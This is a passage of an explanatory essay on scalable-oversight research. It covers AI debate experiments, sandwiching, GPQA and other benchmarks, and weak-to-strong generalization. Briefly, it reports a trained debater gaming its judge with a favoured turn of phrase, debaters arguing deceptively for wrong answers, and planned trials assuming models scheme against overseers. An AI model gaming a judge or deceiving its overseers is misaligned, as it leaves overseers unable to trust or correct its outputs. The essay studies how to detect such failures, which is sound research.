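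Radhakrishnan's team then trained both the debater and the judge. The debater practised against itself and received more reward the more strongly the judge favoured its answer. The judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The team tested both on another 500 questions, and also trained a "blind" judge that saw only the questions and the two possible answers.

| Training steps | Judge with the arguments | Blind judge |
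|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The benefit of reading the arguments grew from about 6 points to about 11. This is a real improvement, but smaller than it looks to a reader who assumes that a judge without the passage can only guess, because the blind judge scored well above 50%. The wording of the answers may have given clues, or some of the passages may have been in Claude 2's training data. Michael and colleagues had warned that this overlap with training data could affect experiments with AI judges.

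If debate favours the truth, judges should become more accurate as both debaters get stronger. Radhakrishnan rated the debaters by how often they won, using the Elo system from chess. According to Bowman, training and selection raised the ratings by about 100 points, enough to win roughly 64% of debates against an untrained opponent. But the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' strength. Radhakrishnan was disappointed, but thought this result probably reflected the abilities of current models and was not clearly evidence against debate.

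### Why nobody could check this explanation

Radhakrishnan may well have been right, but tests on weak models will show no improvement whether debate needs more skilful debaters or never favours the truth at all. Only tests with stronger debaters could distinguish the two possibilities, and models that strong did not exist in 2023. Saunders and colleagues had faced the same problem a year earlier with their simulated debates.

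Unless researchers say in advance how capable a model must be for debate to work, they can blame the next failure on weak models too. Neither Radhakrishnan nor Michael and colleagues set such a threshold. They could have used a score on a separate test, such as how often a model finds a planted error in an argument.

Some rival explanations were easier to test at the time. The debaters never answered each other, which left out the part of debate that is supposed to expose lies. The debaters may also have been too similar in strength for a trend to show, which a team could have checked by adding older and smaller models. Or the judge may have been the limiting factor, in which case human judges would have helped. Radhakrishnan listed human judges as a next step.

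The NYU study was a partial check on Radhakrishnan's explanation, because it replaced the models with people on the same reading test and accuracy in debates went up. Michael reported in 2024 that judges in later experiments had become more accurate as debaters grew stronger, so the explanation looks better supported now than it could have been in 2023.

### GPQA, a test for models that did not exist yet

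QuALITY would be of limited use in future debate experiments, even with better debaters. In a long enough debate, the two sides will end up quoting the entire story, and the judge can then read it. The stories are also on the web, so the researchers had to keep judges offline. Bowman wanted questions that a careful person couldn't answer without relying on the debaters, even with internet access and many hours.

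David Rein and others at NYU released a set of such questions in November 2023, called GPQA, for graduate-level, Google-proof questions and answers. Someone with PhD-level training in one subfield of biology, chemistry or physics writes each hard multiple-choice question. Another specialist in the same subfield then tries it, to check that an expert can answer it. Skilled people from other sciences try it too, with web access and at least half an hour. The researchers wanted questions that specialists could answer but these outsiders could not.

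One question Bowman showed describes a chemical reaction that produces something bright yellow and asks how many distinct isomers the final product has. The colour is a clue, but many papers about the compounds may not mention it. Questions worked best when they depended on this kind of trade knowledge as well as difficult theory.

According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, experts got 65% of the 448 questions right, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the builders had identified, and the outsiders got 34%. Guessing would get 25%. The sandwiching gap is at least 31 points, and it is more natural than the gap on QuALITY because nobody hid anything from the outsiders or rushed them.

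Even specialists often missed the official answer, so some official answers may be wrong. The research group Epoch AI estimated that about 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid, according to LabIndex, another tracking site. Errors at that rate hardly matter while overseers score 50%, but they would become a serious problem if a method raised scores above 90%.

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 with a search tool scored 39%, so someone who copied its answers would have closed only about 16% of the gap between non-experts and experts. A weak debater can search a QuALITY story for a useful quotation, but GPQA questions require knowledge of subjects such as chemistry. A model that cannot work out the correct answer will probably defend it badly, even when assigned that side.

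In the December talk, Bowman said the team would like to run debates between language models on GPQA, but added, "Current language models aren't good enough." According to the accompanying slides, full demonstrations would "need to wait for better LLMs". Bowman hoped, with some ambivalence, that good enough models would arrive fairly soon. Google DeepMind tried debates on GPQA in 2024, and by 2026 Carro and colleagues were able to put debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 before human non-experts without hiding a text or giving the debaters the correct answers.

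Bowman's 2023 view was compatible with the more optimistic view from 2022. The 2022 participants only needed an assistant that knew some things they didn't, and they could make up for its bad arithmetic themselves. In a debate on GPQA, both models have to argue about material that the judge cannot work out alone.

### The strongest case for waiting

None of these researchers set out a general case for waiting, but their results support a fairly strong one.

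Debate depends on abilities that models acquire late. A debater has to understand the question, find the weak step in an opponent's argument and explain it to someone who knows less. If it cannot do these things, the experiment measures its lack of skill. The result may even favor the wrong method, as it would have for a team that chose consultancy over debate after comparing them using only GPT-4.

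Such an experiment is also unlikely to change anyone's plans. When judges' accuracy stayed flat, Radhakrishnan attributed this to the models and carried on, which was reasonable. But if researchers will explain away a failure, they can learn from the experiment only if it succeeds.

Waiting also reduces the work required. Michael and colleagues expected that trying out different rules would be much faster and easier once AI debaters worked. If a study takes a year with human debaters and six weeks with good AI ones, a team that waits nine months and then uses the models will finish before a team that starts immediately with humans, and it will have tested the systems it cares about. This adds a saving in labour to Ord's point about nearsightedness.

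Later work gives the argument some support. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used weaker models as judges and found that debate beat simpler methods only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Anyone who had tested debate only with judges below that level would have concluded that it did not work.

### What waiting would have cost

The case for waiting is much weaker for experiments about people. Human judges are about as capable in 2026 as they were in 2023, so researchers gain nothing by waiting for them to improve. A quarter of the wrong decisions in the NYU debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could rebut the other. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. Researchers can use both findings to train judges, whatever models they have.

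Weak models can also expose faults that stronger ones will share. Before Radhakrishnan's team began training the judge alongside the debater, the debater learned to use a particular turn of phrase that the judge favored. When defending the wrong answer, it began by conceding that the other answer might seem correct at first glance. Training both together removed the problem, but Radhakrishnan expected to have to watch for similar tricks in future.

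Preparation takes time as well. A team has to write the questions, build the platform and find out that judges stop too early. If it starts only once models are good enough, it will lose part of the period in which the test is useful. That period has ended for GPQA. *RIP classic benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the test as "clearly saturated", meaning that leading models do too well on it to be told apart by their scores.

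Waiting also does not remove the need for stand-ins. As long as experts can mark a model's answers, it is not yet the superhuman system people worry about. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes the core difficulty of debate experiments as simulating the future gap between people and such a system. Stronger models improve the simulation, but at some point researchers have to accept an imperfect one.

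The belief that oversight research needs strong models can also become a reason to build them. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that methods such as debate need large models and that some safety problems appear only near human level, and it uses this to justify working at the frontier. Anyone who thinks faster progress is dangerous will see such work as a drawback of the argument.

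### Who wanted to wait

Nobody who ran these experiments appears to have argued for delaying all oversight research. Bowman postponed one set of debates while helping to build the test for them. Radhakrishnan's next steps were to add more tasks, use human judges and run a trial that assumes the models are scheming against their overseers. Michael and colleagues thought that only capable AI debaters could search hard enough for dishonest strategies that break debate, and called this "all the more reason to start trying to build AI debaters". Bowman's later essay *The Checklist* covers the period before transformative AI in a chapter titled "Preparation" and places most of the necessary work there.

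Outside this group, the evidence for a more general belief in waiting is mostly second-hand. In the comments on *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI explained that he had put certain organisations on a list because the idea that "we can't do alignment until we have an AGI in front of us" seemed common there. He was criticising the idea. *Safetywashing* (2024) includes a related argument, that scalable oversight is late-stage capabilities work. Someone who believed this might leave the work to AI companies, which will need better supervision anyway once human labels are no longer good enough. But the paper lists this argument, along with those on the other side, under "dubious intuitive arguments".

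Jan Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment* proposes building an AI system that helps to develop better alignment techniques instead of solving the whole problem in advance, which could be read as a case for waiting. A commenter agreed that such systems were extremely important but gave several reasons to do research beforehand, including that some work has to happen in sequence and that people who have never done good alignment research may not recognise it when a machine produces it. The commenter thought that preparing to use AI researchers and doing the research directly were about equally important.

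The closest thing to an outright defence of waiting came from a forum commenter writing between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The commenter compared alignment to the safety of nuclear fusion, which engineers can hardly study separately from fusion itself. The commenter suggested that AI researchers worried about safety should stay in ordinary AI research and turn to alignment when the technology was further along, but was "very unconfident" about this and would not have discouraged people from working on alignment already. Another researcher gave about a 30% chance to the view that people should concentrate on the period when models can do alignment research themselves, rather than on making progress now, but also listed things to do in the meantime, such as collecting good training data and working out how to recognise good alignment research.

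## When models passed non-experts and then experts

The models Bowman was waiting for in December 2023 arrived within about a year. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On a selected set of GPQA questions, o1 scored higher than specialists OpenAI had recruited to answer them. By 2026 the leading models missed so few of those questions that the test was hardly useful for ranking them, so an experiment with human overseers had to take place between those two dates.

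### What it means to pass people

A claim that a model has beaten people at a test can refer to people working alone, people using web search, or a vote among several people. At a later point, people who use the model no longer do better than the model alone. In the MMLU experiment that Bowman and colleagues ran in 2022, the best variant of the model beat the average person working alone and fell just short of a vote among four people, but it scored about ten points lower than one person using the model as an assistant.

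Overseers can stop adding anything without becoming any less skilled. Suppose an overseer notices 60% of a model's mistakes and replaces each with the right answer, but also overrules 10% of its correct answers. If the model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the overseer repairs 24 of the 40 mistakes and spoils 6 correct answers, which brings the score to 78. If the model gets 95 right, the same overseer repairs 3 mistakes and spoils 9 or 10 correct answers, and the score drops to about 88. With p as the model's accuracy, the overseer breaks even when

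0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.1 × p, which gives p ≈ 0.86

On a test where experts score 90%, this overseer starts to do more harm than good before the model matches the experts. Real overseers probably also notice a smaller share of mistakes as models improve, which would make this happen sooner.

Published test scores show when a model overtook people working without it, but finding out when people using a model stopped doing better than the model alone takes a new experiment with each model. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, well above the 78% that Bowman's participants had reached by pooling their answers. Those participants had used a much weaker assistant, so the two scores don't show how they would have done with GPT-4.

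### Scores beside human baselines

GPQA appears twice in the table below because most developers report scores on its 198-question "Diamond" subset rather than all 448 questions. The Diamond scores come from Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, an archive of test results, and those models' release dates come from Epoch AI.

| Test | Date | Model | Score | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | 34.5% (crowdworkers) | 89.8% (estimate) |
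| MMLU | Dec 2021 | Gopher | 60.0% | 57.2% (Bowman's participants) | 89.8% |
| MMLU | Late 2022 | Anthropic assistant, best variant | 65.6% | 57.2% | 90% |
| MMLU | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 57.2% | 90% |
| MMLU | Dec 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 57.2% | 89.8% |
| QuALITY | Late 2022 | Anthropic assistant, best variant | 66.9% | 48.6% (five minutes) | 93.5% |
| QuALITY | March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | about 90% | 48.6% | 93.5% |
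| GPQA, all questions | Nov 2023 | GPT-4 with search | 39% | 34% (with search) | 65% or 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | about 22% (with search) | 69.7% or about 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | Dec 2024 | o1 | 73.2% | about 22% | 69.7% or about 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% | about 22% | 69.7% or about 81% |
| GPQA Diamond | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | about 22% | 69.7% or about 81% |
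| GPQA Diamond | Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | about 22% | 69.7% or about 81% |

How long models scored between non-experts and experts on MMLU depends on which non-experts they are compared with. GPT-3 was already ahead of crowdworkers when the test came out in September 2020. Bowman's participants were much better at the questions, and models reached their level in December 2021, when DeepMind reported a score of 60% for Gopher. Models passed the estimate for experts in December 2023, when Google reported that Gemini Ultra had scored just above it. The period therefore lasted 39 months if the non-experts are crowdworkers and about two years if they are Bowman's participants.

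The closing date is approximate. Gemini Ultra led the experts by 0.2 points, Google got that result by having the model attempt each question 32 times, and nobody had measured the experts' score directly. A stricter comparison might put the crossing in 2024.

The "experts" in QuALITY are people who have had time to read the story. Claude 3 Opus came within about four points of them in early 2024. Exactly when a model passed them matters less, because experimenters can recreate the expertise gap at any time by hiding the story or shortening the time limit.

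### GPQA from 39% to 95%

GPQA tested non-experts only with web access. GPT-4 with a search tool beat them in November 2023, when the test came out, but only by 39% to 34%. With 448 questions, the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 4.5 points, nearly as large as its lead. An overseer could have learned very little from GPT-4 that they couldn't have found with a search engine.

The useful period began in early 2024. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of February, scored about 50% on the Diamond questions, and GPT-4o scored about the same in May. These models could answer many questions that non-experts couldn't, but they still scored about 20 points below the experts. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 59%.

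Then developers began training models to reason before answering, and scores rose quickly. o1 reached 73% in December 2024 and o3 reached 84% four months later. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had scored 92%. Wang, Lin and colleagues cite this rise in *FrontierScience* to argue for new science tests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest GPQA Diamond score in Vals AI's archive, 95.5%, which means it missed about nine of the 198 questions. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of GPQA questions are invalid. If the same rate holds for the Diamond subset, between 10 and 20 of its questions are invalid, and Gemini must have given the official answer to at least one of them. The top five models scored within 1.5 points of one another, or about three questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

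### Two figures for the experts

In September 2024 OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. The GPQA paper had already reported a score of about 81% for its own experts on the same questions. OpenAI's o1 passed the lower expert score in December 2024, and o3 passed the higher one in April 2025.

o1 and o3 each scored only three or four points above the experts they had passed, which is within the margin of error for 198 questions (about six points for o1 and five for o3). Grok 4 beat the higher expert score more clearly in July 2025, with 88%.

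The two figures differ partly because of how the builders chose the Diamond questions. They kept questions that their specialists had answered correctly and that no more than one of three outsiders had, so the outsiders' average could not exceed 33%, whatever they knew. Some outsiders would have guessed right on another day, but the questions they did guess right were more likely to be thrown out. Their average was about 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

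A program that picked answers at random would therefore have outscored these non-experts. GPT-3.5 scored 31%, comfortably above them, without knowing much science. Non-experts' score of 34% on all 448 questions is a better guide to when models became useful to them.

Selection also raised the specialists' score, because the questions they found hardest were more likely to be removed. Their score was still below 100%, so some questions that a specialist had missed must have been kept. OpenAI's recruits, who had no part in choosing the questions, scored 11 points lower. Some of that difference may be because they were less closely matched to the questions' subfields. But anyone estimating how new experts would do on the Diamond questions should probably start from the recruits' 69.7%, and so accept the earlier closing date.

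### Thirteen months, or seven

The length of the gap follows from these dates.

| Counting from | Until o1 passed 69.7% | Until o3 passed about 81% |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA's publication, November 2023 | 13 months | 17 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10 months | 14 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7 months | 11 months |

The NYU debate study took nearly a year from its first pilots to its final results. A study of the same length that began when GPQA came out would have finished in November 2024, a month before o1. If the team had waited for GPT-4o, the study would have finished in May 2025, after the best models had passed either figure for expert accuracy.

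GPT-4 came out eight months before GPQA. If the questions had been ready in March 2023, and GPT-4 had done as well on them then as it did in November, the gap between models passing non-experts and passing experts would have lasted 21 or 25 months. The wait for a suitable test therefore took about as long as some later teams would have had for the whole experiment.

A published comparison between a model and people can lag far behind the newest models, as one medical study shows. On 30 April 2026, *Science* published a study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from an emergency department. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning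 tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1, which OpenAI had released 16 months before the study appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 the week before. Peer review presumably caused part of the delay, so the researchers would have known their results well before readers did.

The next gap may be shorter. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single index of ability, on which the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason first. GPT-4 and o1 are about 16.5 points apart, which would take nearly three years to cover at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

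A team that wants human overseers therefore has to finish its preparations before a suitable model appears, leaving only the sessions with the model to run. It can also measure the human baselines in advance, since experts and non-experts answer those questions without the model. Their scores will still be valid when the next model comes out.

A team that misses this period can still use an old model. Llama 3.3, released in December 2024 with publicly available weights, scores 50% on the Diamond questions, so anyone could still run a GPQA experiment with a model that scores between non-experts and experts. That would be good enough for comparing two interfaces or teaching judges to ask better questions. But it would provide little evidence about whether the same judges could catch the mistakes of a model released this year, which is usually what people want to know.

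### Cotra's medical example, five years later

On some medical tasks, models have now passed the doctors who would have set the standard for health advice in Cotra's example.

Microsoft announced one such result in October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). In its system, MAI-DxO, several copies of a language model play a panel of doctors who discuss a case. The system starts without a full description of the patient and must decide what to ask, which examinations and tests to order, and when it has enough information to make a diagnosis. This task is harder than a multiple-choice exam, where somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. The system's investigations also cost less than the human doctors' did, according to Lapid (2026) in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

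Park Jeong-min (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that general doctors correctly diagnosed 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% of the time with textbooks and web searches. The system was right 83% of the time. On emergency admissions, which are more ordinary cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

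Searching helped the doctors considerably but still left them 47 points behind, so on these cases the system had clearly passed generalists with or without help. The study doesn't show whether it had passed experts. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this difficult, and Dmytro Syzov (2026) points out on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the study didn't include them. The study also compared doctors with the system instead of asking them to supervise it, so we can't tell whether a doctor who used the system would have beaten the system alone.

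Models had probably overtaken generalists on such cases by April 2025, when o3 was released. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, came out two months later and reported that o3 solved 78.6% of the cases without Microsoft's panel. The *Science* version appeared 16 months after that. Its best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement was due to stronger underlying models. The panel added an average of 11 points to the scores of the models tested in 2025.

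General doctors' performance can no longer serve as the target in a sandwiching experiment on diagnosing cases like these. Researchers can still mark the answers, because the journal published the correct diagnoses. But that makes diagnosis an easier subject than the one Cotra chose. Someone who asks whether to see a doctor about a sore knee wants advice that suits them, and no journal has published the right answer. The emergency cases are closer to everyday medicine, but they also end in a diagnosis that someone can check.

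### Physicists who had to correct their own answers

In physics, models have reached the point where experts can't always supply a reliable answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of theoretical physics, most of them extensions of known results. One problem requires redoing a five-dimensional black hole calculation in four dimensions and solving the resulting equations by computer. This took a co-author of the original calculation about a day, and would have taken another expert several days.

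GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and a computer, solved 49 of the 50 problems, for under $3 each on average. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five models tested solved 21. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46, so they apparently retain much of the research literature from training. The exact scores are uncertain because each model attempted the set only once and some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their answers. But Chandra and colleagues did not remove problems that models solved easily, which would have lowered the scores.

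At first Astra seemed to have missed several more problems. When the physicists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each time Astra's answer matched the corrected one. If three of the original solutions had been wrong, for example, the specialists would have scored 94%, four points below Astra, even though each had chosen a problem they knew well. No single physicist could have attempted more than a fraction of the set.

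Ansari and colleagues had found many faulty answers in public question sets a month earlier. Specialists supplied the new problems and had every reason to get them right, but the problems still contained mistakes that were found only because a model disagreed. The physicists could recognise the errors once they knew where to look. In an oversight experiment, experts may therefore have to re-examine a question whenever the model and the answer key differ, and the researchers need to budget for the experts' time.

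If experts recheck only the questions on which the model and the answer key disagree, they miss any mistakes the two share, so corrections can raise the model's score but not lower it. Shared mistakes are unlikely when the answer is a long number, because independent errors rarely produce the same one, but they are much more likely on a multiple-choice test with four options. Researchers could estimate how common they are by having experts also recheck a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree.

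The remaining errors also differed between models. Some weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional black-hole problem, which an expert would have spotted at once. In one of its failures, Opus took its starting values from a relevant paper, although the question specified different ones. An overseer who saw a sensible method and a genuine reference could easily miss that. This is some evidence that overseers will catch a smaller share of mistakes as models improve, which the example with the 60% overseer did not account for.

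### Research tasks without a single answer

Models score much lower on less well-defined work, though the available scores are also older. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 77% on problems with one short answer, written in the style of the international science olympiads, and 25% on research tasks that should each take a scientist at least three to five hours.

The research tasks have no single answer, so PhD-level scientists wrote a ten-point rubric for each, covering the reasoning as well as the conclusion. An answer needed at least seven points to count as a success. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers. The builders also discarded or rewrote tasks on which OpenAI's models did well, which lowered the 25% score in much the same way that selection lowered the scores of GPQA's outsiders. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and OpenAI has released several much stronger models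 since, so the 25% doesn't show what current models can do.

The larger problem for dating a gap is that there is no human score to compare with the 25%. Nobody knows whether a scientist from another field would score 5% or 40% on these tasks, or whether two specialists would meet each other's requirements. So a model may have passed non-experts in 2024, or none may have passed them yet.

These tasks are hard to score for reasons beyond their difficulty. Agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and OpenAI published a formal proof of that result. Someone who can't follow such a proof can still have a computer check it. In theoretical physics, by contrast, a calculation that gives the right number may rest on a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), which tested models on 106 tasks that involved reproducing or extending published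 physics research, found that some of the remaining failures involved missing arguments and the structure of the theory, not only algebra.

Physicists also have to decide which calculation is worth doing. Chandra and colleagues think current agents are poor at this. In their experience, agents stuck on a hard problem do not readily switch to an easier one that is just as interesting, and when asked to propose new problems, they focus on details that people find dull. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify either weakness, and they expect that other researchers may have had different experiences.

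## Experiments with stronger models, late 2023 to 2024

In 2023, researchers who got disappointing results from debate suspected that their models were too weak, but they had no stronger ones to test. A year later they had tried GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and several results had improved. Better models probably explain only part of the improvement. The researchers had also rewritten their prompts, trained their judges and changed the rules, and at least one of the improvements also appeared with an older model.

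### Small models supervising large ones

In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to study strong models without waiting for superhuman ones, by weakening the overseer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they had small language models supervise much larger ones, with no people involved.

First they trained a small model on the correct answers to a task, which made it a mediocre judge of that task, and had it label new examples. Next they trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a second copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this last score the ceiling, and measured success like this:

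performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, the student scores 77% and the ceiling is 85%. The student has recovered (77 − 65) / (85 − 65) = 60% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor would score 65% and recover nothing, whereas overseers in a sandwiching experiment get credit for copying the model. The ceiling estimates how much the large model knows, as the expert-trained model does in Cotra's design.

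The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 language tests, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. With the smallest supervisor, it recovered about a quarter. Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, and GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap with the smallest supervisor.

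Results were weaker on the other two tasks. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors and sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what the reward model does in RLHF. On this task, students usually recovered about 10% and rarely more than 20%.

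These results make it hard to extrapolate from small models. The confidence term made small students slightly worse and helped a great deal only when the student was far larger than its supervisor, so a team without large models would probably have discarded it. In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap from the same supervisor, so a team that had tried only small students would have been too optimistic about larger ones.

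Burns and colleagues listed several ways in which their experiment differs from the future problem:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may find it easy to copy an overseer's mistakes. GPT-4 had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students in fact copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.
- GPT-4 had probably read human-written text about many of the test tasks. Nobody will have written down superhuman knowledge, so it may be harder to draw out of a model.
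- Small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people.
- Nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, and such models may generalise differently from today's.

The first two differences both make the experiment easier than the real problem, so the poor result on ChatGPT preferences is more informative than the good one on language tests. Irving and Askell trusted failures more than successes for the same reason. Burns and colleagues suggested checking how serious the differences were by having children of about eight supervise the strongest available model.

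They also found that students picked up more of their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered on the language tests by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. A later mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes that the strong model should not train for too long on weak labels.

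This line of work studies how much a model can learn from a poor overseer's supervision, whereas debate is meant to improve the supervision. The two approaches are compatible, and Lang, Huang and Li later tried to combine them in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

### GPT-4 debates before human judges, again

In July 2023, the NYU group used GPT-4 as the debaters and found that judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues began a similar experiment that November, on the same reading test, and published it as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*.

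In the main trial, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates lasted three rounds. Judges saw only the arguments and the quotations, which software had checked against the story. The team recruited 30 judges and kept 21. To avoid using the correct answers in the selection, it chose them by how well they explained their decisions and how often they agreed with one another. These judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

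| Who argued and who judged | Debate | Consultancy | Judge with no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before people (NYU, 2023) | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| GPT-4 before people (NYU, 2023) | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4-Turbo before people | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo before a language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate had shown a ten-point advantage with human debaters, and it now showed the same advantage with a model. This reversed the 2023 result that most clearly favoured waiting. At first glance, a better model seems to have been enough to fix the experiment.

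But the team's first trial, in early November, used an older GPT-4 and didn't select among several arguments. Across all the trials, judges of debates without questioning were right 86% to 92% of the time, and debate beat consultancy whenever the team tested both. So the older GPT-4 could already support a useful debate. Better prompts and rules probably explain more of the reversal than the newer model does, although the questions and judges also differed from NYU's.

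The judges were also less overconfident than participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment, where most of the wrong pooled answers had come with 99% confidence. Khan and colleagues found that people judging debates were, if anything, too cautious. Judges were at least 75% sure of 65% of their decisions, and 94% of those were right. Combining the votes of six judges raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%.

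Stronger models would still have helped. Khan and colleagues read the debates that judges got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of them, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 26%, it had failed to answer its opponent properly.

### Do stronger debaters make judges more accurate?

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan found no strong relation between debaters' strength and judges' accuracy. Three studies in 2024 tested for this relation again.

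Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four models by letting some of them choose among more drafts or revise their arguments after criticism. The debaters played a tournament before a GPT-4-Turbo judge, and the researchers rated them by how often they won, whether or not they were arguing for the correct answer. Then each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge found the right answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. Arguing for the truth was an advantage, especially for stronger debaters. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues had seen signs of both trends in their small comparison of GPT-4 with students.

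There is less evidence for human judges. The team tested two weaker debaters on people, with tournament ratings of 79 and −60, compared with 141 for the main GPT-4-Turbo debater. Judges were less accurate with either of them than in any of the GPT-4 trials. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, even though their ratings were 139 points apart and the better one was 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. People apparently find different arguments persuasive than models do, so a debater's rating with a model judge is only a rough guide to how it will do with people.

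Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind repeated the analysis on a range of tasks with five debaters, using only the debaters' opening arguments. Stronger debaters led to slightly higher accuracy when the text was hidden from the judge, but there was no clear trend when nothing was hidden.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a debater, instead of choosing among existing ones, for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an openly available model, and first trained it on transcripts of earlier debates by people and by GPT-4. They then had it debate copies of itself and trained it to prefer the speeches that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model trained on human judges' decisions in the earlier studies. The debater never received the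 correct answers while it trained against itself.

With training, the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. With that many debates, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Training a consultant in the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

| Debaters | Judge | Judge's accuracy as the debaters got stronger |
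|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, trained and untrained, text hidden (2023) | Claude 2 | No strong relation |
| 20 versions of four models, text hidden | GPT-4-Turbo | Rose clearly |
| Five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, text hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Rose slightly |
| The same five, nothing hidden | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No clear trend |
| Llama 3 during training, text hidden | GPT-4-Turbo with extra training | Rose by 4 points |

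The flat result of 2023 now looks like an exception among experiments that hide the text, but it is less clear that Claude 2's weakness caused it. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was probably no more capable overall than Claude 2, yet training it made the judge more accurate. The later study used a more capable judge that had learned from people, and kept that judge fixed while the debater was trained. Either change might have revealed an existing trend. The 2023 experiment could also have missed a small improvement.

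Arnesen and colleagues qualified the clearest trend in the table, because they thought it was ambiguous whether extra skill still helped among debaters at the level of GPT-4. The tournament mostly showed that good debaters are better than poor ones, which is weaker evidence about debaters far better than GPT-4.

### Quotations, arguments and replies

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that quotations helped judges but arguments and replies did not. These findings held up surprisingly well with better debaters.

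Khan and colleagues gave a model judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. It did best with only the quotations and worst with only the arguments, because a debater on the wrong side can lie more easily in its own words. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy, and model judges that asked questions did worse. Three rounds of debate did not help a model judge more than one round did. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three on any type of task.

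If replies add so little, something else must explain why debate beats consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues looked for that explanation with two new comparisons. Both used one consultant for each answer, and the consultants never saw each other's arguments. In the first, the judge read each consultant's arguments separately, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. In the second, the judge read both consultants' arguments side by side.

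| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, read separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, read side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

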